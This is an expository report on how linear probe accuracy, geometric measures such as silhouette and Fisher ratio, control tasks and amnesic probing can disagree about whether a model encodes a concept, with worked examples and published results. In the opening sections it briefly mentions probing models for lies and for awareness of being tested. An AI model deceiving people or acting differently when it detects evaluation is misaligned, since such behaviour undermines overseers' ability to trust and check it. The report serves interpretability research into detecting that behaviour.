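# When probe accuracy and representational geometry disagree about whether a model encodes a concept

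## What probes and geometric measures each tell us

Probing is a way to find out what information a neural network holds in its internal activity. A researcher runs the network on many inputs, records the numbers it computes partway through, and trains a small classifier, the probe, to predict some property of each input from those numbers alone. The property might be the grammatical category of a word, the truth of a statement, or whether a conversation is a test of the model rather than real use. When the probe predicts well, people commonly conclude that the network "represents" or "encodes" the property. Geometric methods use no classifier. They treat each input's recorded numbers as a point in space and measure how far apart the classes lie and how widely each one spreads. The two approaches often disagree, and they can disagree badly even in cases simple enough to work out on paper.

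*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) dates the earliest probes to 2015. Researchers used them to predict grammatical and semantic properties from fixed word vectors, so they could learn what information those opaque vectors held. Safety researchers now want to study large language models in a similar way, to tell from a model's internals whether an answer is a lie or whether the model has registered that it is being tested. These uses depend much more than the early studies did on what it means to say that a model "represents" something.

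A transformer language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes a vector of numbers for each token, called an activation. Researchers usually take activations from the residual stream, the running sum that every layer reads from and adds to. An activation of 1,000 numbers is a point in a 1,000-dimensional space, so a set of labelled statements becomes a set of labelled points.

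### Probes and their scores

A linear probe gives each activation h a score

s = w · h + b

where w holds one weight for each number in the activation and b is a constant. A positive score means one class and a negative score the other. Training sets w and b from labelled examples while the model itself stays frozen. Geometrically, w is a direction, and the score depends only on how far along that direction a point lies. The points with score zero form a flat boundary at right angles to w. Whatever the activation does in the other 999 directions has no effect.

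We can choose w in several ways. The simplest is to take the difference between the average activations of the two classes. Fisher's linear discriminant multiplies that difference by the inverse of the covariance matrix, which measures how the points scatter, so that noisy directions count for less. Logistic regression picks the weights that make the training labels most probable. A support vector machine maximises the gap between the classes. These methods can return different directions from the same activations, and *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) lists other choices that affect the result, including the regularisation, the optimiser, the treatment of unequal classes and the split between training and test data. A probe's accuracy therefore depends on the training procedure as well as the activations.

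Accuracy is the share of examples that the probe puts on the right side of the boundary, and it should be measured on examples the probe did not see in training. Belinkov imagines a probing experiment that scores 87.8 and points out that the number means little without a comparison. The comparison might be a rule that always guesses the most common class, a probe on simpler features, or a probe on a version of the network with random weights. Probes can decode a good deal from a random network, so it is a tougher baseline than it sounds. In this report, "decodable" therefore means only that a trained probe can read the property above a stated baseline.

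The other common score is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ordering. AUROC doesn't depend on the probe's cut-off. If 5% of a model's answers are lies, a probe that labels every answer honest is 95% accurate but has an AUROC of 0.5. A probe can also have a high AUROC and low accuracy, if it orders the examples well but its cut-off is in the wrong place.

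### Separation and margin

Class separation is the distance between the classes relative to their spread. For scores along a single line, the Fisher ratio is

F = (m₁ − m₀)² / (v₁ + v₀)

where m₁ and m₀ are the average scores of the two classes and v₁ and v₀ are their variances. To apply the same idea to whole activations, one puts the squared distance between the two class averages on top and some measure of total scatter underneath. One can add up the variances of all the dimensions or average them. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, a study of classifiers for toxic comments, average them. In 1,000 dimensions the two conventions differ by a factor of 1,000, so a Fisher ratio without its formula is close to meaningless.

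The silhouette score starts from individual points. For each point, let a be its average distance to the other members of its own class, and b its average distance to the members of the other class (the nearest other class, if there are several). Then

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

and the score for the whole set is the average of s over all points. It runs from −1 to 1. A common rule of thumb calls values over 0.7 strong clustering, over 0.5 reasonable and over 0.25 weak. No training is involved, which is part of the appeal.

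Margin is a geometric measure that depends on a probe, because it is a distance from the probe's decision boundary. The margin of a single example is its signed distance from the boundary, which equals its score divided by the length of w. The margin of a whole training set is the distance from the boundary to the nearest example.

### Four meanings of "the model encodes X"

The sentence "the model encodes truth" can mean that truth is *decodable*, meaning that some probe can read it from the activations. This is the weakest claim, and it doesn't specify what information the probe uses. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe for grammatical category that may succeed by using the identity of the word, which largely determines the category.

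It can mean that true and false statements are *well separated*, so that the difference between them is a large part of how the activations are arranged. The Fisher ratio and the silhouette score measure this separation.

Someone else who says a model encodes a concept may mean that the distinction is *general*, so that the direction separating true from false statements about cities also separates them for statements about chemistry, or in another language. Cross-condition generalisation tests this by evaluating the probe on values of some other variable that were absent from its training data. High accuracy and tidy clusters can both occur without such generalisation. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) reports 100% accuracy and three clean clusters for three types of reasoning, but attributes both results to the format of the tasks.

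Finally, "encodes" can mean that the model *uses* the information, so that changing the information inside the model changes behaviour in the predicted way. Establishing this requires an intervention, such as erasure, which edits activations until no linear probe can read the concept.

In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) formally distinguish whether a feature can be decoded from whether the model uses it, calling these "formation" and "use". They define linear representation relative to a particular model, a location in that model, a precise specification of the feature and a dataset. A feature meets the formation condition if some linear map from the activations predicts it with an average error below a fixed tolerance, and the use condition if a specified intervention on the activations produces the matching change in output. Specifying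 all four elements matters in practice. In the models GPT-J and OLMo 7B, one study in the survey found a linear map from countries to their capitals but none from companies to their chief executives, so the claim that "models represent relations linearly" is neither true nor false until the relation is specified.

A model can "use" information in different senses. *Decodable but Not Actionable* (2026) distinguishes information that the model expresses in its behaviour, information whose activations affect the output at all, and information that lets an experimenter control the output.

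Hardly anyone now disputes that a probe can decode a concept the model doesn't use. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) mentions this as background. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) list "the model uses P" among the conclusions that a probe cannot support. They also rule out judging a model's alignment or safety from probing results. Researchers pay less attention to the fact that a probe can also decode classes that are not well separated. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025), for instance, states that successful probing implies that the classes "form clusters", which doesn't follow.

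### An accurate probe with no visible clusters

Suppose two classes of activations lie in a 1,000-dimensional space. Each activation is its class mean plus independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1 in each coordinate, and the two means are 4 apart.

The best boundary is perpendicular to the line between the class means and crosses it at the midpoint. Along that line, each class follows a bell curve centred 2 standard deviations from the boundary. The probe misclassifies a point only when noise moves it more than 2 standard deviations along the line towards the other class. This happens 2.3% of the time, so the probe is 97.7% accurate. Its AUROC is 0.998. Moving the cut-off to one of the class means would misclassify half of that class, which would lower accuracy to 75% but leave AUROC unchanged. The Fisher ratio along the line is 16/2, or 8.

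Now for the distances. The squared distance between two points is the sum of their squared differences over all 1,000 coordinates. Two independent draws of unit noise differ by 2 on average once squared, so two points of the same class have a mean squared distance of 2,000. Two points of different classes have the same 2,000 from noise plus 4² from the gap between the means, 2,016 in all. The corresponding distances are about 44.72 and 44.90, and the silhouette score comes out at

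(44.90 − 44.72) / 44.90 ≈ 0.004

which anyone would read as no clustering whatever. Individual distances vary by about 1 around these averages, far more than the 0.18 between them. A random pair from different classes is farther apart than a random pair from the same class only about 55% of the time. A nearly perfect linear boundary runs through what looks, by distance, like a single ball of points.

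The disagreement comes from the number of dimensions. In two dimensions, the same clouds with the same unit noise and gap would have a silhouette score above 0.5, and the best boundary would still be 97.7% accurate. The other 998 dimensions contain only noise, which a probe with the right w ignores but which adds to every distance. The Fisher ratio stays at 8 if variances are averaged across dimensions, but falls to 0.008 if they are summed.

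A silhouette score therefore cannot be compared across datasets as if it measured accuracy. Sahoo and colleagues report a silhouette score of 0.245 for toxic and harmless comments in the activations of a small model, Qwen-0.6B, where classifiers reach an AUROC of roughly 0.85 to 0.90. That score is about sixty times higher than the one for the Gaussian clouds, yet the classifiers perform worse. Real activations probably scatter mostly in a limited number of directions, so noise has less effect on the distances.

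Reaching 97.7% accuracy requires knowing the true class means, which a researcher has to estimate. With 100 examples per class, the estimated difference of means has an error with variance 2/100 in every coordinate, and over 1,000 coordinates the errors add up to a squared length of 20. The true difference has a squared length of only 16. Because the error is at right angles to the true difference, the estimate has length √(16 + 20) = 6, and the cosine of the angle between the estimated and true directions is 4/6. Along the estimated direction, each class mean is 1.33 from the boundary instead of 2, and accuracy falls to about 91%. Getting back to 97% takes around 1,000 examples per class. Some published probe results that look like weak encoding may therefore be due only to small training sets.

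### Why a training margin misleads

On training data, the margin is even less informative than distances between points, although it measures the gap along the direction that matters.

*Geometric Insights into Support Vector Machine Behavior using the KKT Conditions* (Carmichael and Marron, 2017) builds on an earlier result about data with at least as many dimensions as examples, give or take one. For such data, there are directions along which every training example of a class projects to exactly the same point, which statisticians call complete data piling. If the points are in general position, such directions exist for any labelling, including a meaningless one.

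So take 200 points of pure unit noise in 1,000 dimensions and label them by coin flips. Look for the shortest w that gives every point in one group a score of exactly +1 and every point in the other exactly −1. All 200 points then lie at a distance of 1/‖w‖ from the boundary, where ‖w‖ is the length of w. For Gaussian noise the squared length of this w is about 200/799 (the 799 is 1,000 − 200 − 1, and comes from the average inverse of the matrix of dot products between the points). The margin is therefore

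√(799/200) ≈ 2.0

or as large as half the distance between the real class means in the example above. A training accuracy of 100% and a wide, empty corridor, all for coin flips. On new points the probe is right half the time.

With the true labels on 200 points from the two clouds, the same construction gives a training margin of about 2.7, most of which would be there even without a concept to find. New points lie on average only about 1.2 on the correct side of this boundary, and accuracy on them is about 88%, slightly below that of the plain difference of means with the same examples. *Optimal Test-Data Piling in HDLSS Classification with Covariance Heterogeneity* (2022) gives the standard criticism that the direction that piles the training data farthest apart depends too much on those data and generalises poorly.

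A probe with more dimensions than examples can still be good. *On the proliferation of support vectors in high dimensions* (2020) studies the regime in which every training point sits exactly on the margin. Some classical guarantees are uninformative there because they depend on only a few points sitting on the margin, yet support vector machines can still generalise well. The training margin doesn't show whether a particular probe will generalise, but margins on held-out examples provide evidence. Another safeguard is selectivity, the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on a task with random but repeatable labels.

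### Visible clusters that a linear probe cannot read

Probes and geometric measures can also disagree in the opposite direction. An example is four tight clusters of points at the corners of a square in two dimensions. The clusters at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) belong to one class, and those at (1, −1) and (−1, 1) belong to the other. In this exclusive-or layout, if each axis stands for a yes-or-no property, the class depends on whether exactly one of the two holds. Anyone looking at a plot of the points can see the four clusters and tell which class each belongs to.

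A linear probe cannot separate the two classes. Both have their mean at the centre of the square, so the difference of means and the Fisher ratio are zero. Each class also projects symmetrically around the centre along any direction, so the AUROC is always 0.5. Logistic regression on equal-sized clusters gives weights of zero. A line placed by hand to cut off one corner would classify three of the four clusters correctly, but nothing in standard training procedures favours one corner over another.

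The silhouette score is not at zero here. A point's own class lies half at distance 0 and half across the diagonal at 2.83, which averages to 1.41, while every member of the other class is at distance 2. That gives (2 − 1.41)/2, or about 0.29. It is some seventy times the score of the Gaussian clouds, so anyone ranking the two cases by silhouette would put the one with a useless probe far ahead of the one with a 97.7% accurate probe. (If one gave each of the four clusters its own label, the score would be close to 1.)

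A failed linear probe is thus poor evidence that information is missing, and Barez and colleagues count that inference among the inappropriate uses of probing. A probe with a hidden layer would easily decode the exclusive-or, but a probe that flexible may compute the property from other information in the activations when the model never did. In the square, a linear probe can perfectly decode each of the two underlying properties. Whether to say that the model represents their exclusive-or, or only that a later layer could compute it, depends partly on the purpose for which we use the word "represents".

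Trained models produce some layouts that no single direction describes. Lee and colleagues collect several examples, including days of the week and months of the year arranged in a circle in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, and numbers along a spiral in three other models.

### What geometry implies about decoding

Geometry and decoding are still related. Neuroscientists have studied the connection for longer than AI researchers have, since they too record from many units at once and ask what a downstream cell could read out. Kriegeskorte and Wei (2021) explain in *Neural tuning and representational geometry* that a linear decoder projects activity onto one axis, while the distances between all pairs of average responses capture every projection together. Combined with knowledge of the noise, these distances determine how well any distinction can be decoded.

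Ordinary distance tracks how easily a decoder can tell two things apart only when the noise is Gaussian, the same for every input and equally strong in every direction. When the noise is stronger in some directions than others, we need to measure distance in units of the local noise, which gives the Mahalanobis distance. Suppose the noise along the line between the two Gaussian means had a standard deviation of 4 instead of 1. The ordinary distance between the means would still be 4, but the best threshold along that line would be right only 69% of the time.

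In the original example, the noise is equal in all directions, and the distance of 4 between the class means correctly predicts the 97.7% accuracy. The silhouette score is misleading because it uses distances between individual noisy points.

Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, prove a more general link. Their subject is the similarity of two representations, such as two networks, or two layers, given the same M inputs. Let X and Y be the two tables of activations, with one row per input and each column shifted to average zero. A decoding target z is a list of M numbers, one for each input: +1 for every true statement and −1 for every false one, say. For each table one finds the linear readout that best matches z, under a penalty that keeps the weights small. The overlap between the two readouts, their dot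 product, turns out to be

zᵀ K_X K_Y z

where K_X and K_Y are M-by-M matrices that record how similar each pair of inputs looks in X and in Y, given the penalty.

The overlap for a single target can be averaged over random targets whose entries are uncorrelated and have equal variance, so that no labelling of the inputs is favoured. The average overlap is then the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of K_X K_Y. With a penalty on the squared size of the weights, this average, scaled to run from 0 to 1, is exactly linear CKA (centred kernel alignment), a popular measure of similarity between networks. With a penalty on the variance of the readout, it is the average squared correlation from canonical correlation analysis. Researchers had justified both measures geometrically, for example because rotating the activations leaves CKA unchanged. Harvey and colleagues show that both also measure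 the average agreement between decoders.

Harvey and colleagues also consider the Procrustes distance, the mismatch that remains after rotating one cloud of points to fit the other as closely as possible. If this distance is small (after suitable normalisation), the average difference between the optimal readouts must be small too. The reverse holds only when the difference between K_X and K_Y is concentrated in a few dimensions, so two representations can have quite different shapes and still support similar readouts on average. The proofs are for regression, where the target is a list of numbers to match. Classifiers are left to future work, so the link to probe accuracy is for now a close analogy.

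An average over decoding targets can hide the loss of a single concept, because it covers every direction in which the activations vary and a safety-relevant concept may occupy just one. Suppose we delete the direction joining the two means from every activation in the Gaussian clouds. For a large sample, linear CKA between the original and edited activations is √(999/1024), or about 0.99, but the best probe's accuracy for the concept falls from 97.7% to chance. Harvey and colleagues also give formulas for the best and worst target, and the worst-case formula would reveal this edit.

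A probe has the opposite limitation, since it tests one target and gives little idea of how much of the overall layout that target accounts for. *Beyond Decodability* probed a speech model, wav2vec2-base, and recovered the identity of the speaker with 94.5% balanced accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, each at its best layer. The two tasks differ in their classes and difficulty, and their accuracies are not shares of a common total, so the higher figure does not show that speaker identity accounts for more of the layout. Some measures fall between probes and measures of overall layout. Manifold capacity, for example, reflects how easily two clouds of activations can be separated after projection to a few random dimensions, so it depends on more than one well-chosen direction.

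There is a case for taking the single readout seriously when the question is what the model can do. The next layer also starts by computing weighted sums of the activations, so it could compute anything a linear probe can read, even something that makes up only a small part of the geometry. But the researcher used labels to find the probe's weights, w, and the model's own weights may pick out different directions.

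## Part-of-speech tags: accurate probes that memorise

Another difficulty is that a probe trained on enough labels can learn the task on its own and use the activations only to identify the word. In part-of-speech tagging, every word in a sentence gets a tag such as singular noun, plural noun or adjective. "Pizza" is nearly always a noun, so a probe that can identify "pizza" from an activation and has memorised its tag will nearly always be right. Its accuracy then shows that the activation identifies the word, which is expected, but not whether the network has learned any grammar.

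Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, found a way to measure how much a probe can memorise this way. They probed ELMo, a 2018 language model with two recurrent layers that read each sentence in both directions. Their data came from the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text labelled with 45 tags.

### The control task

A control task keeps the activations and the set of possible answers but replaces the correct answers with arbitrary ones. Hewitt and Liang drew a random tag for each word type (each distinct word in the vocabulary) and gave that tag to every occurrence of the word, whatever the context. If the draw makes "pizza" an adverb, it is an adverb in every sentence, in the training data and the test data alike. They drew tags at the same frequencies as the real ones, so that both tasks had similarly common and rare answers.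 English grammar doesn't predict these tags. To get them right, a probe has to identify the word and have its tag memorised. Then

selectivity = accuracy on the real tags − accuracy on the control tags

Even a perfect memoriser scores below 100% on the control tags, because some test words never appeared in training. Suppose these make up a share u of the test set, and the most common tag is right for a share m of them. A memoriser that guesses the most common tag for every new word then scores

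1 − u(1 − m)

In ordinary English text, most test words also occur in the training data, so u is small and this ceiling is high. One of Hewitt and Liang's probes reached 94.1% accuracy on the control tags.

The table gives their main results in percent. "Hidden layer" means a multilayer perceptron with one hidden layer of 1,000 units, and "untrained" means recurrent layers with random weights applied to ELMo's own word vectors.

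| Activations | Probe | Real tags | Control tags | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ELMo layer 1 | linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo layer 1 | hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| ELMo layer 2 | linear | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| ELMo layer 2 | hidden layer | 97.0 | 88.2 | 8.8 |
| Untrained | linear | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| Untrained | hidden layer | 97.1 | 95.5 | 1.6 |

On layer 1, adding a hidden layer to the probe raises accuracy by a tenth of a point on the real tags and by more than twenty points on the arbitrary ones. The two probes therefore have nearly the same accuracy on the real tags but differ almost sixfold in selectivity.

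The real and control probes are trained separately, so the control score shows only how much a probe of this kind *could* memorise from these activations. When that score is high, we can't tell from accuracy on the real tags whether the real probe did so. A selectivity of 4.5 therefore doesn't mean that the real probe memorised all but 4.5 points of its accuracy.

Hewitt and Liang also tried to make their probes more selective. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, was then the most popular way to restrain a probe, but it slightly lowered the hidden-layer probe's selectivity, to 4.1. Shrinking that probe's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points, so the usual hidden layers were far larger than the task needed.

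In a harder task, the probe had to find the word that each word grammatically depends on. The control used an arbitrary rule for each word type, attaching every occurrence to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. The probe with one hidden layer did slightly better on the control than on the real task, giving a selectivity of −0.7. But even after tuning for selectivity, the most accurate probe had hidden layers, and Hewitt and Liang accept that researchers might sometimes choose such a probe to extract information that a simpler one misses.

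### Comparing ELMo's layers

Earlier studies had found that probes tag parts of speech more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second. The linear probe is also more accurate on the first layer, by 0.6 points, but its selectivity is 5.4 points higher on the second. The second layer's lead comes entirely from the control tags, where accuracy falls from 71.2% on the first layer to 65.2% on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which is closer to the input, and that probes there rely on it more.

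A hidden-layer probe scores 97.1% on the untrained network and 97.0% on ELMo's second layer, so by accuracy alone the second layer seems to have learned nothing about parts of speech. Selectivity, however, is 1.6 for the untrained network and 8.8 for the second layer. Hewitt and Liang conclude that probes on the second layer must rely on something that emerged in training. This is plausible, but the linear probe still predicts 65% of the control tags correctly from that layer, so many words can be identified from it.

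### The argument for the best available probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, objected to restraining probes at all. They treat probing as an attempt to estimate the mutual information between the tag T and the activation R,

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

where H(T) is the uncertainty about the tag in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the activation. A probe's average prediction loss, its cross-entropy, can never be lower than H(T | R). Subtracting the loss from H(T) therefore gives a lower bound on the information, and a better probe gives a tighter bound. On this view a deliberately weakened probe just gives a worse estimate, and it makes no sense to ask whether the representation encodes the structure or the probe has learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues also ask why memorisation should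 count against a probe, since learning words is part of learning a language.

Pimentel and colleagues prove that if no two sentences produce the same activations, the activations contain exactly as much information about the tags as the raw text does, because one could in principle recover the sentence from them. The same reasoning would cover most networks with random weights, so mutual information can't show that a network has done anything useful with a sentence. They say that future work should instead define how *easy* information is to extract, but they don't offer a definition. Restricting the probe is a crude way to take ease of extraction into account, which seems to me the best defence of selectivity.

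In place of control tasks they propose control functions, which leave the labels alone and change the representation. A control function c removes something from the activation, and the gain is the information lost:

gain = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R))

Pimentel and colleagues compared probes on multilingual BERT, an early transformer language model, with probes on a fixed vector for each word, to measure how much context adds. In English, the remaining uncertainty about the tag was 0.39 bits with the fixed vectors and 0.23 bits with BERT, a gain of 0.16 bits out of 3.61. The estimated gain was positive in only five of eleven languages. In Turkish it was −0.13 bits, an error caused by imperfect probes, since the true gain cannot be negative. They conclude that part-of-speech tagging is a poor test of what a model knows about syntax, because the word alone gives most of the answer. This fits Hewitt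 and Liang's concern that a probe can memorise the tag for each word.

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defended the distinction that Pimentel and colleagues had rejected. They split the probe's loss into

loss = H(T) − I(T; R) + KL

where KL measures how far the probe's predictions are from the true probabilities of each tag given the activation. A low loss can come from informative activations or from a probe that fits the task closely, so there are two things to tell apart. They also show that control tasks and control functions have errors of nearly the same form when both use cross-entropy.

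There is only weak evidence for Belinkov's claim that the two criteria are almost equivalent in practice as well as in theory. Across more than 10,000 probe settings, the rank correlation between them was 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish. Zhu and Rudzicz count this as strong agreement because switching between accuracy and cross-entropy within a single criterion gives correlations that are just as low. A simpler reading is that all these scores are noisy guides to choosing a probe.

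*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) uses Hewitt and Liang's data and code, and measures the length of the message needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. This measure penalises a probe for complexity as well as for errors.

### Control accuracy also depends on the activations

Hewitt and Liang wrote that only the probe itself can learn a control task. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) tested this on GPT-2 in *Probing via Prompting*. They trained 200 artificial token vectors to place before the sentence, so that GPT-2 itself produced the tag without an attached classifier. This method reached 94.28% on real tags and 74.48% on control tags. The difference, its selectivity, was 19.80, the lowest of the three methods they compared. A multilayer probe scored 24.43 and a linear probe 40.81.

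They then reset all of GPT-2's weights to random values. If the probe alone produced the control score, the score should have stayed about the same. The multilayer probe's score fell from 69.58% to 45.71% and the linear probe's from 48.75% to 35.76%. Prompting had seemed the least selective method, but it learned the least from the random network, with its score falling from 74.48% to 7.66%, barely above the 6.58% from always guessing the most common control tag.

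Hewitt and Liang's results already suggested that control scores depend on the activations as well as the probe, since the same linear probe has a different control score on each ELMo layer. In their experiments, however, the control task was *easier* on the untrained network, probably because that network kept ELMo's trained word vectors as input, whereas Li and colleagues randomised everything. Selectivity is therefore most useful for comparing probes on the same activations. Across layers or models, it reflects both the probe's capacity and how easily word identity can be read from the activations.

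Selectivity also depends on the property being probed. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) applied the word-type control to 25 models, the largest being Llama 3.1 8B. For inflection, such as past tense or plural, selectivity was 0.4 to 0.6 (on a scale where perfect accuracy is 1). For the lexeme, the base form that "walk" and "walked" share, linear probes on English were 80% to 100% accurate in early layers, but selectivity was close to zero. Li and Subramani attribute the high accuracy mostly to surface correlations. But a word's form nearly determines its lexeme, so the real task, like the control, is a lookup by word. Selectivity would therefore be low even if the model represented the lexeme well.

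### Shuffled labels on inputs that never recur

Probes for truth, deception or evaluation awareness usually classify whole statements or prompts. In 2021, Belinkov found it unclear how to extend control tasks to properties of sentences. Many researchers now shuffle the labels among the examples. Barez and colleagues define a control task this way, as random labels on inputs, and take high selectivity to mean that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property".

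The original control was informative because a probe could reuse what it memorised, and shuffling removes that feature. A memorised tag for "pizza" helps at test time because the word appears again, whereas a unique sentence never reappears, so memorising its label doesn't help. In the formula for the ceiling, u is now 1, so the best possible score is m, the share of the most common label, which equals chance when the classes are balanced. The control score will then be near chance for both a linear probe and a very large neural network, and "selectivity" is just accuracy minus chance.

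Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *From Seeds to Semantics*, give an unusually clear example because they also report training accuracy. They probed the intermediate states of an image generator to predict which of ten classes the finished image would belong to. With shuffled labels, the median probe fitted 95.14% of its training examples, so the probes could memorise well. On held-out examples they averaged 10.03%, where chance is 10%. The real probes averaged 50.50%, and the difference of 40.47 points is their selectivity. Chen and colleagues take the shuffled-label result as evidence that the real probes had not just memorised their training examples, but testing on held-out examples had already ruled that out. They had also shuffled the test labels separately, so a probe could beat chance only by luck.

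The same pattern appears in *Knowing Before Answering* (2026), which probes language models that answer from retrieved documents and sorts the state of the evidence into three classes. Across 13 models, probe accuracy ranged from 0.69 to 0.91 with real labels and averaged 0.332 with shuffled ones. Subtracting this baseline of about a third from every result tells us nothing new about any of the probes. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) uses a control that assigns each question a fixed random answer, and it attributes any above-chance accuracy on this control to the probe's capacity, but capacity can't help a probe predict random answers to questions it didn't see in training.

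Shuffled labels can still catch scoring mistakes. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), a probe that had to name an object's colour got credit if the answer was among its top ten guesses, even though there were only about eight colours. The probe for one Llama model scored 0.824, but the control probe, trained on shuffled labels, scored 0.882. Without the control, the study would have wrongly concluded that colour was decodable in all six models.

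### Controls for a feature that does recur

Designing a better control for modern probes starts with identifying what, besides the concept, recurs in both training and test data and could reveal the label. *Refit the Probe* (2026) moves in this direction by shuffling the labels of whole sequences together, so that each position keeps its usual mix of labels. Its control probes match the score achievable by predicting labels from position alone.

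In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) had LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B reason step by step through questions from 25 tasks, and saved the activation at each generated token. They then copied each activation into a run where the model had to answer the same question immediately. They labelled the activation "recovering" if the model answered correctly and "failed" if it didn't. A linear probe predicted this label for unseen questions with an average AUROC of 0.836 on LLaMA and 0.796 on Qwen.

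Activations from early in the reasoning recover the answer more often than later ones, so a probe might succeed just by reading position. Mehrafarin and Konstas built two controls to check:

- The *origin control* gives every activation at a given position the same random label. Positions recur across questions, as words do across sentences, so a probe can solve this task by memorising a label for each position.
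- The *within-position control* shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. Each position keeps its true success rate, and a probe can do well only by predicting that rate.

On LLaMA, the control probes had an average AUROC of 0.615 for the origin control and 0.552 for the within-position control. On Qwen, the averages were 0.599 and 0.532. Most of the real probes' success therefore doesn't come from position. On Causal Judgement, a task about everyday causes, the Qwen probe barely beat chance, with an AUROC of 0.524, and did slightly worse than its origin control.

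The two controls can disagree, as they do for two Qwen probes with almost identical scores:

| Task | Real probe | Origin control | Within-position control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.801 | 0.539 | 0.592 |
| Tracking three shuffled objects | 0.802 | 0.711 | 0.532 |

The object-tracking probe looks much less selective under the origin control, because a probe can easily memorise arbitrary labels for positions. But the real success rates vary little with position. Predicting from those rates alone gives an AUROC of only 0.532, so position cannot account for the probe's 0.802. The within-position control is more useful because it tests how well the suspected shortcut would predict the real labels.

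The control covers only that shortcut. Shuffling within a position also randomises which questions the model recovers, so a probe that detected easy questions would still beat the control, even if it couldn't distinguish a helpful activation from an unhelpful one within the same chain of reasoning.

### Confounded labels and unused information

High selectivity on a well-built control task is good evidence that a probe's accuracy does not come from memorising the recurring feature, but it does not rule out a confounded label. Suppose every false statement in a dataset contains the word "not" and no true statement does. A probe that detects "not" is 100% accurate. Shuffling the labels breaks their link with both "not" and falsehood, so control accuracy falls to 50% and selectivity reaches its maximum. Prompt format can be a confound in the same way.

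Catching this requires a different comparison. Besides shuffled labels, *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses a classifier that takes only short character sequences from the text as input, and none of the model's activations. If that classifier does as well as the probe, the wording alone could explain the result.

Selectivity also cannot show that the model uses what the probe reads. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) tested this by training sentence encoders on data where a property such as tense did not help with the main task. It also kept words associated with the property from appearing in both the probe's training and test data, so the probe could not succeed by memorising word types. Belinkov recounts that probes could still learn to predict such properties.

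## Erasing grammar from BERT: readable information and its use

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, the main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. One encoder was trained only on pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense, and a second was trained on the same number of pairs with mixed tenses. Probes predicted tense with 82.8% accuracy from the first encoder and 82.9% from the second, where guessing gives 50%. The same comparison for whether the subject was singular or plural gave 78.8% and 79.5%.

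Most of this information came from the pretrained word vectors that both encoders started with. With random starting vectors, accuracy for tense fell to about 63%, again with almost no difference between the encoders. Networks can even retain noise. In a toy version, a network judged whether two strings began with the same letter, and the researchers inserted an irrelevant "c" at a random place in half the strings. A probe could still detect the "c" well above chance, though less well in smaller networks. Testing whether a model uses a property therefore requires removing the property and seeing how the model's behavior changes.

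### How amnesic probing works

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with grammar in BERT, which predicts words from the context on both sides. Each of its activations has 768 numbers. They removed grammatical properties with iterative nullspace projection (INLP), a method from *Null It Out* (2020):

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from the activations.
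2. Subtract from every activation h its component along the probe's weights w, which gives h′ = h − (w · h / ‖w‖²) w. That probe now gives every activation the same score. (A probe for many classes has one set of weights per class, and this step removes them all.)
3. Train a new probe on the edited activations and remove its directions too.
4. Stop when a new probe does no more than one point better than always guessing the most common class.
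5. Pass the edited activations to the rest of the model and measure how its word predictions change.

One round of deletion is rarely enough, because several directions can each carry part of the information. In the Gaussian example from the first section, a probe trained on 200 examples was 91% accurate, and its direction had a cosine of 4/6 with the true difference between the class means. If we delete that direction, the means are still 4 × √(1 − 4/9) ≈ 3.0 apart. A new probe trained on plenty of data would be 93% accurate, more accurate than the first. *Refit the Probe* therefore recommends training a new probe on the edited activations before drawing any conclusion from an edit.

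### What BERT lost

The table shows the results when BERT's input includes the word it has to predict. Without any edit, it predicts 94% of words correctly. All figures are percentages except the number of directions.

| Property | Most common class | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Words right after INLP | After random removal | After INLP, labels returned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
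| Dependency label | 11.4 | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 | 73.8 |
| Fine part of speech | 13.2 | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 | 92.7 |
| Coarse part of speech | 31.8 | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 | 97.3 |
| Named entity | 86.1 | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 | 96.1 |
| Start of phrase | 59.3 | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 | 97.0 |
| End of phrase | 58.5 | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 | 96.9 |

(A dependency label gives a word's grammatical role, such as subject or object.)

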